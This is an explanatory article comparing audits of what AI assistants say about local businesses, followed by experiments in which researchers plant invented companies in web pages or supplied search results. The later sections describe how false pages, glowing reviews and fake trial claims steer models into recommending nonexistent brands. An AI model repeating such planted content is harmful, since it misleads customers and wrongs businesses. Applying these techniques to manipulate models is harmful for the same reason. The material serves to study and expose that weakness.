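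Local recommendations may be steadier than this suggests. SparkToro found more consistent results in small markets, where answers kept naming the same few regional firms. How often a brand appears is also more stable than its position in the list, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Lists for a city with four well-known emergency plumbers would probably be similar from day to day.

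SparkToro did not study how the assistants described the brands, so its results do not show whether the errors change too. A new run with different businesses could still give a business-level rate near 11 percent. The confidence interval already allows for ordinary variation in which businesses appear, but not for changes that affect every answer at once, such as a new model or a new supplier of business listings.

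A single run also can't show whether the errors are persistent. The model might describe the same 20 businesses wrongly every time because a page about each is out of date. Or every business might have an 11 percent chance of a false claim in any one answer. In that case, if ten customers each received a fresh description of all 182 businesses, about 69 percent of the businesses would be described wrongly to at least one customer. Repeating the prompts would help show which explanation is closer to the truth. Among the original 20 businesses that the model recommends again, nearly all should still have errors if outdated pages are the cause, but only about one in nine should if the errors are random.

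This matters to an owner who tries to fix an error. If the model gives the wrong hours for the Leeds plumber in half of its answers, a single check after the owner edits the listing has a 50 percent chance of not showing the error, even if the edit had no effect.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same sets of 200 questions to three AI search services, daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals, to measure how much the cited sources vary. In one set of answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5 percent of the citations (95 percent interval 5.5 to 12.5) and Runner's World 6.0 percent (4.0 to 8.0). These intervals overlap, so the apparent lead could have been noise. The cited pages changed little, and Sielinski attributes most of the variation to the services.

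SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift* reports that ChatGPT replaces 74 percent of its citations each week in Germany, but 60 percent in Britain and 42 percent in France. The rate is the share of websites cited in one week that were absent the week before. ChatGPT cited only three or four websites per answer, so replacing two or three of them is enough to produce a rate near 74 percent. BrightEdge's *AI Search Citations*, from another marketing software vendor, calls the core of AI citations "remarkably stable". But it covers five AI services, and SISTRIX also found stable cores in Google's AI Mode, though seldom in ChatGPT.

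An assistant can cite new sources without giving new facts. If ten directories list the same address for the Leeds plumber, an assistant that cites a different one each week will give the same address every time, even if the directories copied an outdated address from one another. High citation turnover is a good reason to repeat the audit, but it doesn't show that the error rate would change.

The result is also hard to transfer to other assistants, because they recommend different companies. The marketing agency BusySeed put 2,500 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produced 56,819 pairings of a company with a prompt. BusySeed's *Do AI Engines Recommend the Same Companies?* (2026) reports that only one assistant named the company in 88.4 percent of these pairings, and all three did in 3.2 percent. The study's advertised total of 170,457 analyzed answers is exactly three times the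 number of pairings. Some of the disagreement between assistants is probably chance, because a single assistant seldom repeats its own list. Even so, an audit of Gemini would largely examine different companies, with different pages behind their descriptions.

According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro's study also left open how many runs are needed for a reliable figure and whether answers collected through an API match what real users see.

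### How retelling changes the result

A subheading in Sostav.ru's Russian report on the audit mistakenly presents unconfirmed accreditations as errors. The subheading is also the page's description, which search engines and social networks often show beside a link, so someone who sees only the preview gets that claim without the explanation further down.

The article also changes its word for "claim" partway through, from a Russian word for a statement to *pretenziya*, which usually means a complaint. Read literally, it reports that 99.5 percent of 182 complaints about personal identification proved justified, which makes the model's best result look like its worst. This was probably a translation error, since the passage opens with a close translation of PPC Land's sentence "Not all claim categories behaved alike".

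PPC Land also stretches the result by saying that the same arithmetic recurs in other research on AI accuracy. One of its examples is a survey by the marketing agency NP Digital, in which 47.1 percent of marketers said they encountered AI inaccuracies several times a week. That figure is a share of marketers, and it depends on how much each of them uses AI, so it can't be compared with a share of claims or businesses.

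## Other audits of what AI assistants say about companies

Other firms have checked what AI assistants write about companies, and their headline figures differ widely. Empirank found false claims about 11 percent of businesses. The software company Insites found mismatched details for 44 percent of the businesses that ChatGPT recognized. Searchable, which sells AI visibility tracking, reported that assistants described 93 percent of a group of London businesses inaccurately. All three tested an OpenAI model and published their results in the summer of 2026.

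The auditors asked different questions, counted different things as errors, and used different reference records. The choice of records alone can turn a small error rate into a large one.

### Audits against public listings

In July 2026, Insites asked ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity directly about each of 10,000 American local businesses, then compared the details in their answers with the business's Google Business Profile. According to Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?*, ChatGPT recognized 93.59 percent of the businesses and Perplexity 93.15 percent, but both did much worse on the details.

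| Result | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All details match | 55.58% | 48.05% |
| Wrong phone number | 30.09% | 38.81% |
| Wrong website | 15.59% | 16.9% |
| Wrong business name | 6.38% | 5.18% |
| No details match | 1.68% | 1.04% |

*Results for the businesses that each assistant recognized, from Insites. One business can have several wrong details.*

Phone numbers are the largest source of mismatches, but Insites points out that many businesses advertise a call-tracking number, a separate line that forwards calls to the main one and records which advertisement prompted them. If an assistant gives a tracking number for the Leeds plumber and the Google listing shows the office line, Insites counts an error, even though calls to the tracking number reach the plumber. Owners also let their Google listings go out of date, in which case Insites counts a correct number as an error.

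Insites expects call tracking to lower the true error rate only a little. Even if every mismatched phone number was fine, the other rows imply that 16 to 24 percent of the businesses ChatGPT recognized still had a wrong name or website, depending on how much the rows overlap. That is much lower than 44 percent, but still considerable.

*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, shows how much an error rate can depend on the record used to check the answers. The agency asked seven AI systems 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The error rate was 73 percent when the answers were checked against the company's Google Business Profile and 36 percent when they were checked against its customer service pages. When an assistant cited a source, the number was missing from the cited page 7 percent of the time.

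None of these is clearly right. Google listings often show a head office line, which is a poor check on a customer service number. Large companies also publish many numbers. Seer found several for IHG Hotels, all of which may reach IHG. The 7 percent figure errs in the other direction, because a cited page can be wrong. Seer began the test after ChatGPT reportedly gave someone a scammer's number for Chase. In the test, 59 percent of the sources the assistants cited were third-party sites. Most plumbers have fewer phone numbers than a hotel chain, so the reference record probably matters less in Insites' data than in Seer's.

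Seer's ranking of the assistants is harder to accept. It puts ChatGPT last at 68 percent accuracy, but the overall match with customer service pages was 64 percent. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the two figures must come from different comparisons or different sets of answers.

SOCi's *2026 Local Visibility Index*, published in January 2026, covers about 350,000 locations of 2,751 American chains, from coffee shops to mortgage brokers. SOCi asked each assistant to recommend ten businesses for every trade and area in the study. It also checked the business profile information the assistants gave against Google Maps. ChatGPT scored 68.3 percent for accuracy, Perplexity 68.0 percent and Google's Gemini 100 percent.

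Gemini's perfect score is an artifact of the method. SOCi notes that Gemini takes its local data from Google Maps, and the test used Google Maps as its answer key. If Google Maps shows an old closing time for a shop, Gemini can repeat it and be marked correct, while ChatGPT can give the right time and be marked wrong. Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google* mentions that Gemini draws on Google Maps but not that the answers were checked against it, so a reader could easily conclude that Gemini makes no mistakes about shops.

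SOCi's tables label the other two scores as a percentage of profiles, so a profile with one wrong field probably counts as inaccurate, as in the Insites test. The 350,000 locations are the sample for the entire index, which includes ordinary search rankings and social media. ChatGPT recommended only 1.2 percent of them, and if SOCi judged accuracy only for those, the score comes from about 4,000 profiles.

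ChatGPT did better in SOCi's test than in Insites', possibly because chains have marketing departments that keep their listings consistent. But ChatGPT's information about Batteries Plus Bulbs shops was accurate in only 58.1 percent of cases, compared with 68.6 percent for retailers in general, even though the chain's Google profiles were 99.1 percent complete.

In *The AI visibility benchmark*, Insites found that ChatGPT and Perplexity tended to be more accurate about businesses that had complete Google profiles, many reviews and consistent directory entries. The assistants may learn more from such records. But a neglected profile is also less reliable for checking answers, so some correct descriptions of businesses with poor listings may have been marked wrong.

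Birdeye, which sells software for managing listings and monitoring AI results, published *AI vs. traditional search* in August 2025 and revised it the following March. Its current title is about whether AI is ready for local search in 2026, but the original publication date means its test is at least a year older than Empirank's and therefore predates the Yelp licensing deal.

Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers* describes a study in which Birdeye asked for recommendations for dentists, healthcare, restaurants and self-storage, using 2,400 "near me" prompts from urban, suburban and rural parts of Illinois. Birdeye compared six assistants with Google, Bing and Yelp, and checked whether the businesses they returned were real, open, relevant and nearby. Google and Bing roughly tied for first. ChatGPT did about as well as Yelp but returned 40 percent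 fewer listings than Google and Bing, and the Chinese model DeepSeek came last.

Some of the errors that Birdeye describes would barely affect the results of an audit of individual claims. An assistant may give the correct name, address and cuisine of a restaurant that has closed, or accurately describe a clinic that is 40 miles away, but neither recommendation is useful to the customer. Birdeye's post ranks the platforms and grades the severity of their errors from 1 to 5, but it gives no overall error rate to compare with the other audits' rates.

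VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* has a similar mixture. It scores four companies' models on 345 local prompts from more than 50 cities, with and without web search, and checks each recommended place against Google Search and Google Maps. The score combines accuracy, completeness, plausibility and whether the place meets the user's requirements. VOYGR discloses that it is building a service to verify the businesses that models recommend.

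### Audits against companies' own records

Two large audits relied on what companies know about themselves, because a company knows its own prices and staff better than Google does. The first comes from Profound, which sells a checking product called FactCheck. According to Profound's *About FactCheck* (2026), a customer loads its records into a "Knowledge Base" and marks the prompts it wants checked. Software then splits the assistants' answers into single factual claims, compares each one with the records, and labels it accurate, inaccurate or not relevant.

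Profound analyzed more than 158,000 claims collected in this way, as they stood on August 14, 2026. Between 4.3 and 6.8 percent were inaccurate, depending on the assistant. Claude had the second-highest rate, more than 1.3 times ChatGPT's. Claude's rate was at most 6.8 percent, so ChatGPT's must have been between 4.3 and about 5.2 percent.

Profound's analysis left out every claim without a clear verdict, so its result should be compared with Empirank's error rate among the claims it could settle, rather than its overall rate of 1.9 percent. According to the figures in PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (2026), 3.1 percent of the settled claims were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 5 percent. The two results for OpenAI's models are therefore fairly close, even though Empirank used public web pages and Profound used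 private records.

Profound also merged claims that meant the same thing, so a false price that ChatGPT gives in a thousand answers counts once. The rates are therefore shares of distinct claims and do not measure how likely a customer is to read something false.

Customers' choices may raise or lower the rates. Companies probably mark prompts about subjects that worry them, which would raise the error rate. They can also report a claim that FactCheck has wrongly labeled inaccurate, and Profound then removes it from their view. This may lower the error rate, because companies have less reason to look through the accurate claims for missed errors.

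Assistants had the most trouble with prices, which made up 12 percent of the claims but 24 percent of the errors. An assistant was about 2.3 times as likely to be wrong about a price as about anything else. Profound suggests that prices may stand out partly because they are easy to check, and also because they change often and old ones stay online. The second explanation seems more likely, since ease of checking would explain why so many price claims received a verdict but is a less convincing reason for such a high share of them being wrong.

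Old prices can stay on a company's own website too. Profound found that 54 percent of brands had at least one inaccurate claim that cited their own content. For example, the Leeds plumber might raise the call-out fee from £80 to £95 but leave the old fee in a blog post. If the assistant quotes £80 and cites the post, FactCheck marks the claim as inaccurate, even though the plumber published that price. An auditor who used the plumber's website as the reference record could mark the same claim as correct.

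At least 54 percent of these brands had a false claim of some kind. Any brands with errors only from other sources would raise that share.

Searchable relied on its clients' employees instead of records. Its software shows them the claims that AI assistants make about their company, and they mark each one as correct or incorrect. Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report* covers 32,556 claims that employees of 1,704 companies had reviewed by July 29, 2026. They marked 3,005 of them (9.2 percent) as false. The rate was 8.1 percent for ChatGPT and 11.5 percent for Perplexity. Searchable counts a claim as false if it is outdated, describes a different company, or is made up.

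An employee can settle many claims that an outside auditor can't, such as an undocumented founding year, so Searchable's results give a rough idea of how many of Empirank's unsupported claims might be false. If ChatGPT's 8.1 percent applied to all 1,257 of Empirank's testable claims, about 102 would be false. Empirank found 24, so the other 78 would make up about one in six of the 479 unsupported claims. This is only an illustration, because Searchable's clients include many software firms and few may resemble a local plumber.

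Employees are not neutral judges, however. They choose which facts to review and may start with the ones that look wrong. They may also be slow to correct a flattering mistake. In Searchable's data, awards and certifications had the lowest error rate, at 3.4 percent, and prices had the highest, at 13.5 percent. An owner has an obvious reason to flag a wrong price but little reason to flag an award the firm never won.

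The low rate for awards is still informative, because accreditations were the claims Empirank could confirm least often. If most such claims are true but poorly documented, that would explain both results.

Among companies that reviewed at least 20 facts, 75 percent found at least one false. If errors were independent, a 9.2 percent error rate would have affected at least 86 percent of these companies, so the errors must have been somewhat concentrated in particular companies. Searchable's breakdown by sector is consistent with this. Employees of AI companies flagged 18.5 percent of facts as false, compared with 7.6 percent in retail. Searchable attributes the difference partly to AI companies being young and having fewer settled sources about them.

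Company size made a smaller difference. The rate was 9.4 percent for firms with up to 50 staff and 6.3 percent for those with more than 250. Other companies have checked what AI assistants say about their own brands without using a panel of clients, as the agency Seer Interactive did in *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*.

### When a missing answer counts as an error

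Searchable has also run tests in which it graded the answers itself. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on the test that produced the 93 percent figure. Searchable asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini for facts about 165 London businesses, including their services, contact details and staffing. It collected 13,365 answers, 81 per business, and checked them against LinkedIn profiles and Companies House, the British company register.

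An answer could fail this test without containing a false statement, either by omitting a large part of the firm's essential services or by not providing a fact available in public records. With 81 answers per business, almost any firm will have one such gap. When Searchable counted only false facts, the share fell to 50 percent of small and medium-sized businesses and 32 percent of large ones.

The 93 percent figure counts an invented phone number the same as a response that no number could be found, although the invented number does the customer more harm. Omissions still matter to businesses, such as a plumber whose boiler repairs are never mentioned.

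The records that Searchable used can also be misleading. Companies House gives the date a company was incorporated, so a plumber who began trading in 1998 and formed a company in 2006 has a registered start date of 2006. Many small firms use their accountant's address as their registered office. Company size and founding year were among the weakest areas in the London test, and in both, a correct answer can disagree with the register or an old LinkedIn profile.

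The London results help show whether errors persist or come and go at random, which Empirank could not determine from a single run. Lagonsin reports a fabrication rate of 5 percent for small and medium-sized businesses. If that is a share of answers, and if each answer carried the same independent risk, about 98 percent of these firms would have had at least one false answer among their 81, but only half did. The errors must have been concentrated in certain firms, probably because the assistants kept running into the same gaps in information and using the same bad sources. This makes random errors less likely for Empirank's 20 businesses too, although Searchable asked the assistants about named firms rather than for recommendations.

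A larger Searchable test from July 2026 covered British high street retailers. The same three assistants answered more than 72,000 questions about the retailers' identity, contact details and location, according to Retail Focus' *Nearly two thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot*. One answer in 16 was false, and 64 percent of the retailers had at least one false answer about them. The most common mistake was a wrong postcode. Searchable graded the answers against what it calls each retailer's verified information.

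Business Up North's *More than half of Leeds’ high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot* reports that in the Leeds part of this test, the assistants answered more than 4,300 questions about shops and gave a false fact about 57 percent of those shops. Electronics stores fared worst. Unlike plumbers, shops have premises that customers visit and map services record, but the Leeds figure is still closer to the plumber's situation than anything in the American audits.

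### How often assistants confuse two companies

Empirank's audit could not measure how often the model mixed up two firms. Other audits tried to, and their estimates ranged from about 1 to 8 percent.

The best-known figure comes from LLM Listed, which examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity described 250 companies in 20 industries. In August 2026 it reported that the assistants confused 5 percent of the companies, which would be 12 or 13, with a different business. But the figure also appears in its list of findings without a denominator, right after one given as a share of responses. If 5 percent of responses contained a mix-up, the assistants could have confused many more companies.

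LLM Listed found that the assistants identified founders correctly in 70 percent of responses and headquarters in 85 percent, but its findings do not name the record it checked the answers against. They also do not show whether the other 30 percent of responses about founders gave the wrong name or no name. The company also found that assistants "materially" misunderstood local businesses four times as often as national brands, but its findings do not define "materially".

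Insites provides a more transparent estimate. For 1.68 percent of the businesses that ChatGPT recognized, or about 157, none of the details matched, and Insites thinks ChatGPT was probably describing a competitor or an unrelated firm. This is probably an undercount. If ChatGPT gives the right name for Smith Plumbing in Leeds but the phone number of Smith Plumbing in Bradford, Insites records a wrong phone number rather than a mix-up. The 6.38 percent of businesses with a wrong name probably include more mix-ups, along with harmless differences such as a trading name in place of a legal one.

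Company size seems to matter a good deal. Lagonsin reports that in the London test, the assistants confused or misattributed the names of small and medium-sized businesses at a rate of 4 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for large companies. Small firms are more likely to share an ordinary name with someone else, and they have fewer web pages that could correct an assistant's mistake.

AIMCLEAR scored 6,952 comparisons between the claims of one unnamed, well-documented brand and the output of five AI systems. MediaPost's *AI found crediting brand trademarks to rivals* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited the brand's trademarks to four competitors in 8.2 percent of queries about product names. The model made the same mistake in tests on May 19, 25 and 26, 2026. AIMCLEAR reviewed 1,231 resellers' pages, and all of them named the right owner, so the model probably did not copy the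 error from a reseller. This result covers only one model and one brand, so it can't be generalized to other companies.

For a small local firm, a mix-up rate of a few percent seems plausible. That is lower than the error rate for phone numbers, but a mix-up does more damage because every fact in the description may belong to another firm. Business-level error rates don't reflect this difference, because a firm with one wrong digit counts the same as a firm with another company's entire description.

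### Why the error rates differ so much

Part of the difference between Empirank and Insites comes from the kind of question each asked. Insites chose the businesses and asked about each by name, while Empirank checked only businesses the model recommended. Insites found that ChatGPT never recommended 40.88 percent of the businesses in the Insites sample in five queries that did not name them. Businesses that appeared in both ChatGPT's and Perplexity's answers averaged 133.4 Google reviews, compared with 10.7 for those that appeared in neither. The Insites sample therefore includes thousands of little-known firms that would rarely have entered an audit like Empirank's.

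A direct question also gives the assistant less choice about what to state. If a user asks for the Leeds plumber's phone number, the assistant has to find one, give a doubtful one or say it can't find one. In Seer's test, the systems supplied a number 91 percent of the time. When an assistant recommends the plumber, it can leave the number out and mention something it found on a page.

Error rates also depend on the type of fact checked, since one wrong digit makes a phone number wrong, while a statement such as "repairs boilers" is true of nearly any plumber. Almost all of Empirank's many identity claims were confirmed, which lowers its claim-level error rate. Insites compared a handful of contact details, on which sources often conflict. Profound's customers supplied prices and terms, which change more often than a firm's name.

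Some auditors also allow only two outcomes. Insites records a match or a mismatch, so any detail that disagrees with the Google profile counts as an error. Empirank kept unsupported claims separate from errors, while Profound and Searchable calculated their rates only from claims that received a verdict.

Business-level rates also depend strongly on the number of claims tested per company, as the formula linking the two rates predicts. Empirank tested about seven claims per business and found an error for 11 percent of businesses. Searchable's figure of 75 percent comes from companies that reviewed at least 20 facts each. Searchable warns that companies that check only two or three facts often find nothing wrong.

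These differences can roughly reconcile the Insites and Empirank results. Without phone numbers, Insites' business-level rate falls from 44 percent to between 16 and 24 percent. Empirank's rate could be as high as 16 percent by chance alone. Outdated Google profiles and the larger number of obscure businesses in the Insites sample could easily account for the remaining gap. Insites' match rates for only the businesses that ChatGPT recommended would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of businesses.

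An owner who wants to know whether customers will get the right phone number can learn more from Insites than from Empirank. Empirank's method is better for claims about services and history, many of which only the owner can verify. Most of the claim-level rates in the table are below 10 percent, while most of the business-level rates are between about 30 and 75 percent.

| Audit | What the assistant was asked | Reference record | Claim-level error rate | Business-level error rate |
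|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirank, August 2026 | To recommend local businesses | Businesses' own and other web pages | 1.9% (3.1% of settled claims) | 11.0% |
| Insites, July 2026 | About named local businesses | Google Business Profile | – | 44.4% ChatGPT, 52.0% Perplexity |
| SOCi, January 2026 | To recommend businesses; profile details of chains | Google Maps | – | 31.7% ChatGPT, 32.0% Perplexity, 0% Gemini (share of profiles) |
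| Birdeye, August 2025 | To find businesses "near me" | Whether listings were current, correct, relevant and close | – | – |
| Seer Interactive | For named companies' phone numbers | Google profile, customer service page or cited page | 73%, 36% or 7% | – |
| Profound, August 2026 | Prompts marked by each brand | The brand's own records | 4.3–6.8% of settled claims | At least 54% |
| Searchable, July 2026 | Questions from its tracking service | Employees' judgment | 9.2% | 75% (companies that reviewed 20 or more facts) |
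| London test, from Lagonsin, June 2026 | About named businesses | LinkedIn and Companies House | 5% smaller firms, 2% large (fabrications) | 50% smaller firms, 32% large |
| High street test, from Retail Focus, July 2026 | About named retailers | Retailers' verified information | About 6% of answers | 64% |
| LLM Listed, August 2026 | About named companies | Not given in its findings | – | 5% (confusion with another company only) |
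| AIMCLEAR, May 2026 | About one brand's products | The brand's own claims | 8.2% of product-name queries (trademarks, Claude only) | – |

*Error rates in the audits. A dash means that the published findings give no comparable overall rate. Rates for Insites and SOCi are the shares that did not fully match.*

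## Experiments with invented companies

Because an audit is only as reliable as its reference record, some researchers invent a company. They know that any sales figure or founder's name an assistant gives for it is false. If they also wrote every page about the company, they can usually tell which page a false statement came from. They can then change the pages and repeat the question. If the answer changes, the new text is the likely cause.

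### Ahrefs's invented paperweight maker

The best-known experiment comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes two months of tests using Xarumei, an invented luxury paperweight maker. Makosiewicz checked that the name returned no Google results, then built a website with AI-written text and a paperweight priced at $8,251.

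Makosiewicz asked eight AI products 56 questions. Grok, xAI's assistant, wrote the questions, and most of them had a false premise. One was how Xarumei was handling the backlash over a defective batch of paperweights, although no such batch existed.

In the first round, the assistants could draw only on the company's website. Before the second round, Makosiewicz added a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to the website. There he denied several rumors, including that another company had bought Xarumei, and declined to give details such as unit sales. He also placed three false accounts on other sites: a flattering blog post, a supposed insider's answers on Reddit, and an article presented as an investigation on the publishing platform Medium. The accounts contradicted one another and the FAQ. The Medium article corrected some details invented in the other two but added its own, including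 a founder named Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland.

| Product | First round: company website only | Second round: FAQ and false accounts added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 53–54 of 56 answers right | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers; planted claims in under 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often declined to treat Xarumei as real | Repeated the Medium and Reddit accounts; planted claims in about 37–39% |
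| Google's AI Mode | Often declined to treat Xarumei as real | Repeated the Medium and Reddit accounts |
| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated false founders, cities and sales; planted claims in about 37–39% |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated false founders, cities and sales |
| Microsoft Copilot | Handled neutral questions but accepted false premises | Blended all three false accounts |
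| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answered that the brand did not exist | Gave the same answer and used none of the pages |

*Results by product, from Makosiewicz.*

With 56 questions, "under 7 percent" means at most three answers and 37 percent means about 21, a difference too large to be due to chance. Makosiewicz concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false."

### How much of the conclusion survives

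Roger Montti, a search marketing writer, disputed this conclusion in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He counted 49 leading questions among the 56. One asked for the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, which presupposes that the company makes them and that some are defective. The false accounts gave names and numbers that fit such questions, while the FAQ mostly refused to give any. In Montti's view, the assistants were choosing between pages that answered the question and a page that did not, rather than between lies and the truth.

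Montti's other main objection is that Xarumei had no history. A real company has reviews, links from other sites and years of consistent mentions, which can help a system recognize its official website. Without them, he argues, Xarumei's website had no more authority than the Medium article, and there was no true account for the assistants to choose over false ones.

Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions in both rounds, so the leading questions can't explain why the answers changed, though they probably raised the error rates. The added text is by far the most likely reason for the change. Gemini at first found no evidence that Xarumei existed, but once the new pages were online, it named Jennifer Lawson as the founder.

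Montti overstates his case when he says that the test contained no lies. Xarumei sold nothing, so every sales figure was false no matter who published it. ChatGPT also described the FAQ as official and relied on it, so the assistants had some way of telling which website belonged to the company. But Montti is right that the test shows little about how assistants treat a firm with years of independent reviews.

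He also credits Perplexity with sensibly guessing that the user had misspelled Xiaomi. This seems generous, because Perplexity insisted that Xarumei made smartphones. A real firm with an unusual name would not benefit from such a guess.

Makosiewicz's claim about detail is the weakest part of his conclusion. The false accounts were more detailed than the FAQ, but they also answered the questions more directly, and there were three of them. Any of these differences could have mattered. He could have separated them by giving the FAQ exact figures of its own. He also added the FAQ and the false accounts at the same time, so we can't tell what effect the FAQ would have had alone.

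In late 2025, five of the eight products repeated false text about a company with almost no other published information, even though the company's website contradicted the text. The two ChatGPT models rarely repeated it.

### One invented company among five real ones

In July 2026, the marketing agency Fractl published a more tightly controlled test, *Where AI recommendations actually come from*. Fractl gave nine models a buying question and six simulated search results, each about a different company. Five of the companies were real competitors. The sixth was either a real small company (Attio, which makes customer management software, or the storage service pCloud) or an invented one with a name such as Vantreno or Korvath.

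The researchers varied three things about the sixth result:

- its position, which was first, in the middle or last
- its text, which was either a bland directory entry or a glowing review with a rating of 4.8 out of 5
- the instructions, which invited the model to use the results, simply presented them, or told it to recommend only providers it was confident existed

Each model completed 672 runs, for a total of 6,048. As a check, Fractl searched the answers for a made-up name that it had not put in any result, and did not find it. The invented companies in the answers therefore came from the supplied text.

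When the instructions invited models to use the results, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each recommended the invented company in 94 to 100 percent of runs. The rates for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were between 56 and 65 percent. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, had the lowest rate, at 31 percent. In its other runs, it left the company out and wrote that it could not verify the company.

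The study's design implies about 96 runs per model with these instructions, so Fable 5 recommended the invented company roughly 30 times. It was still the only model that usually left the company out and gave its reason. ConsumerAffairs' September article on the study, *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), overstates this result by reporting that Fable 5 "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable.

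All nine models recommended the real small companies in at least 85 percent of runs under the default instructions, so they were not simply avoiding obscure names. In a separate test, Fractl asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each of 12 invented companies existed, and it never said yes in 48 attempts. But it recommended an invented company almost every time a search result described one.

With the skeptical instructions, eight of the nine models recommended the invented company in only 0 to 4 percent of runs, but gpt-oss still did so in 78 percent. Some of the older models also recommended obscure real companies less often, while the newest ones kept recommending them in at least 96 percent of runs.

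Favorable text could also change the order of the real companies. When a real company came last in the search results, replacing its bland entry with a glowing review moved the company up an average of 4.1 places in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 1.9 places in GPT-5.6's. The replacement produced no gain in Fable 5's answers. One of Fable 5's answers included a caution that the praise came from a single review-style page.

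Fractl sells AI visibility tools, but it discloses this interest and has released its data. The more important limitation is that the researchers gave the models the false page. On the live web, a search system must first find that page and place it among the sources, a step Fractl did not test. Nicole Franco of Fractl told ConsumerAffairs that the high rates applied when the business was part of the information the model received.

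### Invented brands in real search results

To make their test more realistic, Luo and Chen (2026) used actual search results for 225 products, most of them on Chinese pages, in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. They saved the pages and replaced the main brand on some of them with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They then asked 12 models for recommendations.

With three altered pages at the top of the results, models recommended the invented brand in 13.3 to 73.8 percent of answers, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recommended it in 20.9 percent of answers and o4-mini in 28.4 percent. When the researchers left the pages unaltered, none of 275 answers contained an invented brand.

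A single altered page led the models to recommend the invented brand in 2 to 27 percent of answers when the page came first in the results, and in 1 to 4 percent when it came lower down.

The risk also varied a good deal by trade:

| Category | Answers that recommended the invented brand |
|---|---|
| Dining | 81.7% |
| Personal services | 60.6% |
| Dietary supplements | 60.0% |
| Hospitality | 31.7% |
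| Phones and computers | 22.8% |

*Averages over 12 models with three altered pages, from Luo and Chen. These are five of the 15 categories.*

Luo and Chen also asked some of the models for recommendations without any web pages. The more the models agreed on real brands in a category, the less likely they were to recommend an invented one later (r = −0.65). Most models can name the leading phone makers, but probably few can name plumbers in Leeds, so plumbing is probably closer to dining or personal services in this respect. However, all the local questions in the main test were about Shenzhen. A smaller English test included restaurants in San Francisco, and its categories had the same order of risk.

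Some answers included claims that were not in the altered pages. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented screen protector and added that technical communities often recommended it. An owner who tried to trace such a claim would find no source.

Luo and Chen's results for skeptical instructions seem to conflict with Fractl's. Luo and Chen told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources. The share of answers that recommended an invented brand rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 24 points among the closed commercial models. They think the instruction made the models pay more attention to the invented brand. Another possible reason is that three altered pages agreed, so a model that looked for agreement would have found it. Fractl supplied only one false page and told the models to recommend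 only providers they were confident existed.

### How much a familiar name helps

Two other academic studies tested whether assistants favor companies they already know. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models descriptions of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the descriptions were identical, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

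This advantage was easy to overcome. In a head-to-head comparison, an invented brand won about half the time if its rating was just 0.075 stars higher. When the invented brand's description cited a clinical trial that had never taken place, the models chose it 73 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent otherwise. Claims of limited stock raised its share only to about 12 percent.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) found a much smaller advantage for real names when the models had full product pages to read. Four models ranked five pages in response to shopping questions from the Italian market. The researchers changed the brand and product names on one page but kept the rest of its text the same. Across 38,400 rankings, that page placed an average of 0.44 positions higher with the real names (3.21) than with invented ones (3.65).

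A less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one, and a more popular brand did not do significantly better than a less popular one. This suggests that once a page is among the sources, being known at all matters more than being famous, which is mildly encouraging for small firms. Rewriting the page without changing its facts gained only 0.02 places.

The name probably had more effect on Chu and Hou's models because nothing else distinguished the products. Fractl similarly found that when all six search results were equally bland, famous names such as HubSpot and Google Drive most often ranked at the top.

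Kriplani and Wang (2026) found in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* that when an otherwise informative article mentioned an invented brand once, the brand appeared in up to 62.7 percent of answers to related questions.

### Tests on the live web

Several journalists and marketers have put false pages online, where the assistants had to find them on their own. In March 2026, reporters at China's state broadcaster, China Media Group, invented a wristband called Apollo-9 with features including "quantum-entanglement sensors". *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models recommended the wristband within hours after more than a dozen promotional articles were published. ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected, which leaves open whether Qwen's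 search answers were affected.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes inventing a hot dog eating contest for technology journalists and naming himself the winner in a single article on his own website. ChatGPT and Google repeated the result within 24 hours. A Business Insider reporter then invented a later contest but did not displace Germain as champion. Germain thinks his version lasted because several other pages had mentioned it by then, including a BBC article explaining that it was false.

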